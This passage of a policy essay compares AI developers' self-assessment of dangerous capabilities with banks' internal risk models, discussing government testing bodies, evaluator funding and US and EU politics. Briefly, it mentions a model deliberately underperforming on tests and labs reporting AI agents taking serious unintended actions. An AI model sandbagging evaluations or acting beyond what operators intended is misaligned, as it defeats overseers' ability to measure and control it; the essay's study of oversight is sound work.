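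Tests also have to be replaced with harder ones as models improve. The simplified tasks that Barnett and Thiergart describe can reassure evaluators only while models fail them. Once models pass, the tasks no longer distinguish a model slightly above the threshold from one far above it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, add that a capability score is only one input to an estimate of risk, which covers how likely harm is and how bad it would be. They consider AI risk modelling still in its infancy.

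If Anthropic's account is right, the dispute over Fable 5 involved a test that no longer distinguished between models. The demonstration that apparently alarmed the government showed the model finding a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without anyone bypassing their safeguards. The same result might have been alarming a year or two earlier. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) makes the general point that the most advanced models are exposing the limits of today's testing systems.

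As AI tests age, a developer becomes less attached to its old ones, but the authority's position gets worse. Bank regulators can leave standardised risk weights unchanged for years and still fall back on them, whereas official AI tests that nobody had updated for two years would be nearly useless. An authority that wants to be able to withdraw a self-assessment right must therefore keep paying for an alternative it hopes not to need, and such spending is easy to cut.

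### Developers revise their own frameworks

Safety frameworks change almost as fast as the tests. METR lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the second version of OpenAI's and the third of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has since released version 3.0, which Delaney and colleagues cite and date to 24 February 2026, and it changed the framework again in May.

Companies rewrite their frameworks so often that they would miss the power to do so more than they would miss any particular version. If an authority set the thresholds, a developer that found one badly drawn, or merely inconvenient, would have to persuade officials to change it. This loss doesn't depend on past spending, so it would be as great for a company that wrote its first framework last week.

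Developers have good reasons to revise their policies. A threshold written before anyone had seen the models it covers may turn out to describe the wrong danger. But the same freedom lets developers loosen a commitment just as it starts to constrain them. The February version of Anthropic's policy was less absolute about stopping, which explains the title of Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Nine months later the company paused voluntarily, so its written policy was a poor guide to what it would do. This time the company was more cautious than its policy suggested, but lawmakers who rely on such policies cannot count on that.

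### When the law is built around company frameworks

Authorities, too, can sink time and money into self-assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account and include them in reporting requirements. Officials then learn to read them, write guidance about them and set up offices to receive them. Little of that would help an authority that wanted to measure dangerous capabilities itself.

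Under Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, several requirements would depend on the developer's own safety framework. Each developer would publish a framework and follow it, certify every year that it had done so, and report on its risks every six months. An independent evaluator would review the latest report. An agency would check the reviews and could ask for fines, stop the developer from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict those already in use. Most of this would improve on California's law, because someone other than the developer would have to say whether the risk was acceptable. But if Congress later wanted to do without company frameworks, it would also have to rewrite the rules on certification, reporting and penalties.

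Under one option in the proposal, lawmakers could try to prevent overreach by forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of risk and limiting it to listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant danger. This would protect developers from arbitrary officials, a reasonable concern after June, but it would also leave the agency with little reason to learn how to assess a model. Anthropic separately recommends building up government evaluators who could eventually replace private ones, which conflicts with the restriction unless the restriction expires.

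The risk of entrenchment therefore comes more from the authority than from the developer, because a developer's tests lose their value within months regardless of the law, while an agency built to review company documents could last for decades.

Common standards would make the company's document easier to replace. The 2025 comparison scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. If a law required every framework to cover the same points in the same order, officials could later replace a company's threshold with their own without changing the rest. Touzet and colleagues outline a scheme that goes further from the start, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the result and regulators compare it with a limit fixed beforehand. This resembles the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach and would give developers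 the same reason to keep their risk estimates low.

### Drafting choices that would create or avoid a cliff

No legislature has yet let a developer's own evaluation decide what safeguards it needs, so lawmakers can still limit how much a developer would lose if its evaluations stopped counting. The most dangerous choice would be to excuse a developer from expensive security whenever it finds its own model harmless. The developer would then have no reason to build that security, and if the authority later rejected the finding, it would need months to build it while the model was already on sale. Requiring a minimum level of security for every large model, whatever its evaluations show, would limit the loss, as the output floor does for banks.

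If self-assessment also protected a developer from lawsuits, losing that protection could suddenly expose the company to claims far larger than the cost of any delay. The protection would become more valuable as more people used the model. Anthropic proposes that compliance with a federal law should not confer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability, which would leave developers with no such protection to lose.

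The developer's loss also depends on when the checks happen. In June Amodei argued that the release of a model that fails high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". In the hypothetical example, reversing a release costs about five times as much as blocking one, so an authority that tests before release will less often have to impose the larger loss. If it finds a problem later, it could let the developer keep selling the model under tighter safeguards while the outside body does its work. That is reasonable when a test result is doubtful, but not when there is good evidence that the model is helping someone build a weapon.

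Regulators could also avoid entrenchment in AI in a way they can't in banking, because developers replace their models every few months, while a bank's permission covers loans that stay on its books for years. If the law made each evaluation valid only for the model it describes, the authority would have to make a new decision for each new model. An authority that had lost confidence in a developer could then refuse its next evaluation without affecting its existing models, which would be little harder than refusing at the start. The law would need to define how much a developer may change a model before it counts as new, or companies could avoid the decision by calling every release an update.

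## Whether governments would depend on AI developers and protect them

If the law required a new decision for each AI model, some authority would have to judge each model well enough to defend its decision. Bank supervisors struggle to do this, partly because banks know their own models best and partly because governments protect their largest banks. An AI authority would find it harder to get access to the models than to understand them, and governments might protect AI developers one month and restrict them the next.

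### What a government can test for itself

The best recent evidence of what officials can do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. It built a simulated company network in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre and tested whether three OpenAI models could break into it without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two newest models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

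The institute designed the network and did not plant a weakness in it, so its finding did not depend on OpenAI's tests or OpenAI's account of them. The finding is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

The institute still needed OpenAI to provide the models and a way to run them with their cyber safeguards disabled. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not show how the models behave in public use. But a test with the safeguards on might have been more dangerously misleading. If a model refuses a task, the tester cannot tell whether it could have done it, and a criminal might later get round the refusal or steal the model. Only the developer can give evaluators the access that Barnett and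 Thiergart suggest, which is to versions without safety training that evaluators can train further, while the public gets only a monitored service.

Regulators' ignorance of how the model works, one source of their dependence in banking, matters less in AI. AI developers do not choose their models' abilities one by one, as a bank's modellers choose their variables. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers learn what a model can do only by testing it, and sometimes not even then. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the prediction of a new model's abilities "a fun guessing game". Officials with the same access as the developer's own testers therefore start at much less of a disadvantage than bank inspectors do.

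Outsiders can also check one another's findings. The private evaluator Irregular ran different tests on GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a sharp improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Bank supervisors, by contrast, may have to wait years for enough defaults to confirm a finding about a loan model.

Testing a model reveals little about how its developer runs it. A government could have tested Anthropic's model thoroughly without noticing that the company had left its bioweapon filters off for contractors. Officials need the right to inspect the company's records to find that kind of fault, much as bank supervisors do.

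### Seventeen days without new models

The British institute depends on companies' consent for everything it tests before release. In September 2026 it discovered that it also depends on the US government's consent. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, which Kelly described as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

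The Trump administration then changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days. They note that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and could gain it only through new legislation.

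Such a law might help less than it seems. Parliament could forbid a developer to sell a model in Britain until the institute had tested it. If the US government told the developer not to give the institute the model, the company would probably obey, and British customers would not get it. Bank supervisors in the euro area seldom face this problem, because the banks they supervise are mostly based there.

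### Legal powers, budgets and staff

EU law lets the ECB demand the information it needs from a bank, question the bank's staff and inspect its premises. Banks also pay fees that cover the ECB's supervisory costs. No public body that tests AI models has powers, money and experience on that scale.

| Body | Legal right to what it needs | Resources | Possible response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
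| ECB | Yes, including on-site inspection | Fees from supervised banks | Raise capital requirements or revoke model permission |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | About $80 million a year | Advise and publish |
| US centre (CAISSI) | No | $10 million a year | Advise |
| EU AI Office | Yes, including access to models | About 140 staff planned in 2024 | The Commission can impose fines or restrict the model |

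Britain's AI Security Institute has used its money well. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, covering cyber, chemistry and biology. The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has attracted leading specialists despite paying less than private companies. So the usual explanation for regulators' ignorance, that the government cannot hire the right people, is only partly true.

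The American body is in a much worse state. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its assessments of models. Congress began asking why in August.

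Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. If the centre had more money but published no results, it might test models very well, but outsiders could not tell whether its advice followed from the tests.

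Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls on the government to start rebuilding its expertise now. In a step towards this, the House science committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder to close, but would not by itself oblige developers to cooperate.

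OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that wanted to keep officials dependent on it would be unlikely to do that. OpenAI may prefer competent government testing to sudden orders like those the government issued to Anthropic in June.

The EU has the strongest legal powers. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. But the staff of about 140 that it planned for its AI Office in 2024 included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and their work covered the whole AI Act. It is too early to tell how well the Office can use its new powers.

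All these bodies also have to keep up with the models. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament in September that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). At that rate, the tasks would be about five times as long after one year and 28 times as long after two. He added that most recent models had improved even faster. An agency that lost its best staff for two years would have to rebuild its tests almost from scratch.

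### Who would pay outside evaluators

Governments could hire expertise instead of building it. Private firms and non-profit organisations already test advanced models, and they can supply governments with tools. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), for example, reports that the data company Scale has published a test of chemistry risks. But such suppliers may have ties to AI developers. In 2025 Meta, which develops advanced models, bought a 49% stake in Scale. That does not make the test a bad one, but a government relying on it would need to check it with particular care.

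The method of payment affects whom an evaluator has to please:

| Who pays | Who would normally choose the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, under a contract | The developer | The evaluator wants to be hired again |
| All large developers, through a levy | The authority | It needs a new law, and officials able to choose well |
| Taxpayers | The authority | Politicians can cut the budget |
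| Donors, as with METR | The evaluator | It has limited money and no right of access |

A levy looks best, because the developer would pay without choosing its own examiner. Banks already pay for their supervision in much this way. If a full set of outside tests cost $10 million, which is probably an overestimate, testing one model would use up CAISSI's budget for a year. The levy would not have to be large to cover this. In August, Anthropic was heading for annual revenue of $65 billion, and a 0.1% levy on that would raise $65 million from that company alone.

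Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a British system of accredited evaluators. The AI Security Institute would help define what a firm must be able to do, the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met the standard, and government contracts would give them steady work. The institute already publishes Inspect, free evaluation software that several other countries' institutes use, so new firms would not have to build everything themselves. The government has announced an £11 million fund to encourage innovation in checking AI systems.

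The proposal would create more evaluators but would not solve the problem of access. Certified firms would also use their certificates to win private contracts. The accreditor would need to ensure that a firm could fail a developer's model without losing its income. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the institute would need a wider remit and must avoid overstretching its technical staff.

Barnett and Thiergart would have outside experts judge whether a developer has justified the assumptions behind its tests, such as the assumption that they drew out the model's best performance. This needs fewer people than repeating every test. It also suits cases where repeating a test would not help, because a model that deliberately underperformed for the developer might do the same for the government.

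Security is a more difficult objection to outside testing. Each evaluator that holds an unprotected model gives thieves another possible target, and tests can go wrong. Narayan lists the AI Security Institute itself, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the organisations that reported AI agents taking serious actions their operators had not intended. A government could reduce the risk of theft by having evaluators work on the developer's premises, but this would make them more dependent on the developer. The risk of tests going wrong requires stricter controls wherever the testing takes place.

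Governments that use outside evaluators still need the public capacity that Schuett and colleagues want them to build, because officials who know nothing about testing cannot tell a good evaluator from an accommodating one. The ECB could use consultants in its review of banks' models because its own inspectors worked alongside them.

As in banking, governments would therefore depend on AI developers, mainly for access. Most of this dependence would exist even if no law had ever relied on developers' own evaluations, so by itself it makes a self-assessment right as hard to refuse in the first place as to withdraw later. It would entrench the right if lawmakers treated developers' tests as a reason to spend less on public ones, or if officials had to prove a developer wrong before they could act. It might also do more damage than in banking, because an AI authority that stopped accepting developers'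 tests would immediately need more expertise, whereas a bank supervisor who withdraws approval of a bank's own model needs less.

### The French, German and Italian paper of November 2023

Governments have already tried to get something like a self-assessment right for their own AI companies. In November 2023, the EU institutions were finishing negotiations on the AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many purposes. In a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct.

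The three governments' plan would have required each developer to publish a model card, a document describing what its model could do and where it fell short. Companies that broke the code would have faced no penalties at first, though the EU could have introduced them later if violations occurred. The governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying technology mostly alone.

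France had a promising developer in Mistral AI, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Both companies opposed strict rules for foundation models, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The governments also had a reasonable argument that if compliance was expensive, large American companies could afford it more easily than European start-ups, and the EU might end up with strict rules and no developers of its own.

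The three largest EU countries got only part of what they wanted. The deal reached that December imposed binding duties on the most capable models, but the Act lets developers use a code of practice to show that they comply. The threshold for the strictest duties was high enough that, at the time, it mainly affected American companies. That made the compromise easier to accept than the output floor, which falls most heavily on Europe's own large banks.

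Mistral and Aleph Alpha show how uncertain a national champion can be in this industry. Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral within three months of the deal, which embarrassed those who had defended the company in the name of European independence. During 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the leading general-purpose models. A government can expect a large bank it protects to still exist in twenty years, but it could easily write a law for an AI company that soon stops competing.

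### Competitiveness, delay and pre-emption

Since 2025, American and European governments have cited competition as a reason for caution about regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. The European Commission at first refused, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It did not change the timetable for testing the most capable general-purpose models.

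The argument resembles the one over bank capital but differs in who benefits. If the EU relaxes its rules for advanced models, most of the relief goes to American companies. Airbus wants cheap and capable AI tools and has little reason to care whose model it uses. European governments may therefore defend companies that use AI more strongly than those that develop it.

In the United States, politicians friendly to the industry have concentrated on pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state laws. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Obernolte and Trahan draft of June 2026 would suspend those laws.

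Trump has also preferred promises to legal duties. In September 2026 he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and ABC News reports that his administration has not explained how it will monitor them. The pact is weaker than a self-assessment right because it does not require the companies to get permission for anything. But if Congress later wrote a law in a hurry, the pact would be an obvious model.

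### How AI developers differ from large banks

Almost every rich country has a large bank of its own to protect, but there are few leading AI developers, and nearly all are American or Chinese. Most other governments are like a country whose banks are foreign-owned, so they can be strict without much political risk. But the 17-day interruption to British testing showed how little they can do if the developer's home government stops cooperating.

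AI has no equivalent of the Basel Committee either, so no country can veto another's decision to withdraw a self-assessment right. The United States could withdraw one on its own. Its most likely reason for hesitating would be fear of falling behind China. Unlike worries about bank capital requirements, that fear extends well beyond the profits of the companies involved.

Military interest gives governments another reason to protect AI developers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Officials who regard a model as important to national defence may resist anything that delays it. They may also want more control over it than an ordinary regulator would. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance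 and fully autonomous weapons. Banks that lend to a country's exporters rarely face such pressure from its defence ministry.

The US government showed the same mixture of support and control in July. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reported that the government was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described this as a shift of power from the companies to the government. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Even so, a company that needs the government's goodwill to choose its customers cannot count on the government to defend its independence.

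### When politics turns against developers

In June, the US government cut off Anthropic's newest models for more than two weeks over a disputed test result. It would not have done so if it treated AI developers the way governments have treated their own banks. It is hard to imagine a finance ministry closing its largest bank's main business for that long on similar grounds.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

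Bills that are unlikely to pass are weak evidence of what a government will do. The 99-to-1 vote is better evidence, because senators of both parties rejected a measure that much of the industry wanted. It showed that the industry could not rely on either party when the public was worried. It did not show that senators wanted strict safety tests, since many were defending their states' right to legislate and some objected to particular harms, such as those to children and musicians.

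Banks were deeply unpopular in Europe after 2008, but they kept their internal risk models because governments feared that higher capital requirements would reduce lending. Governments do not yet depend as much on AI developers, because customers can often keep an older model or switch to a competitor, but this dependence will grow as companies come to rely on particular models.

Governments' tendency to protect national champions therefore carries over to AI less reliably than their dependence on developers does. This tendency is strongest in the United States, where the companies are, but public anxiety and the government's own wish to control the technology work against it there. It would grow if the law gave developers a valuable benefit, such as protection from lawsuits, because their home government would then have a specific advantage over foreign competitors to preserve.

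Federal pre-emption of state law could entrench a self-assessment right even if politicians later turned against the companies. Democrats take over the majority in Congress in January, and *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that the industry-backed group Chamber of Progress wants the new Congress to write federal safety standards. Suppose those standards relied on developers' own evaluations and pre-empted state law. If Congress later lost confidence in the evaluations, California and New York would not have been enforcing their own rules in the meantime, so Congress would have no working American alternative to copy.
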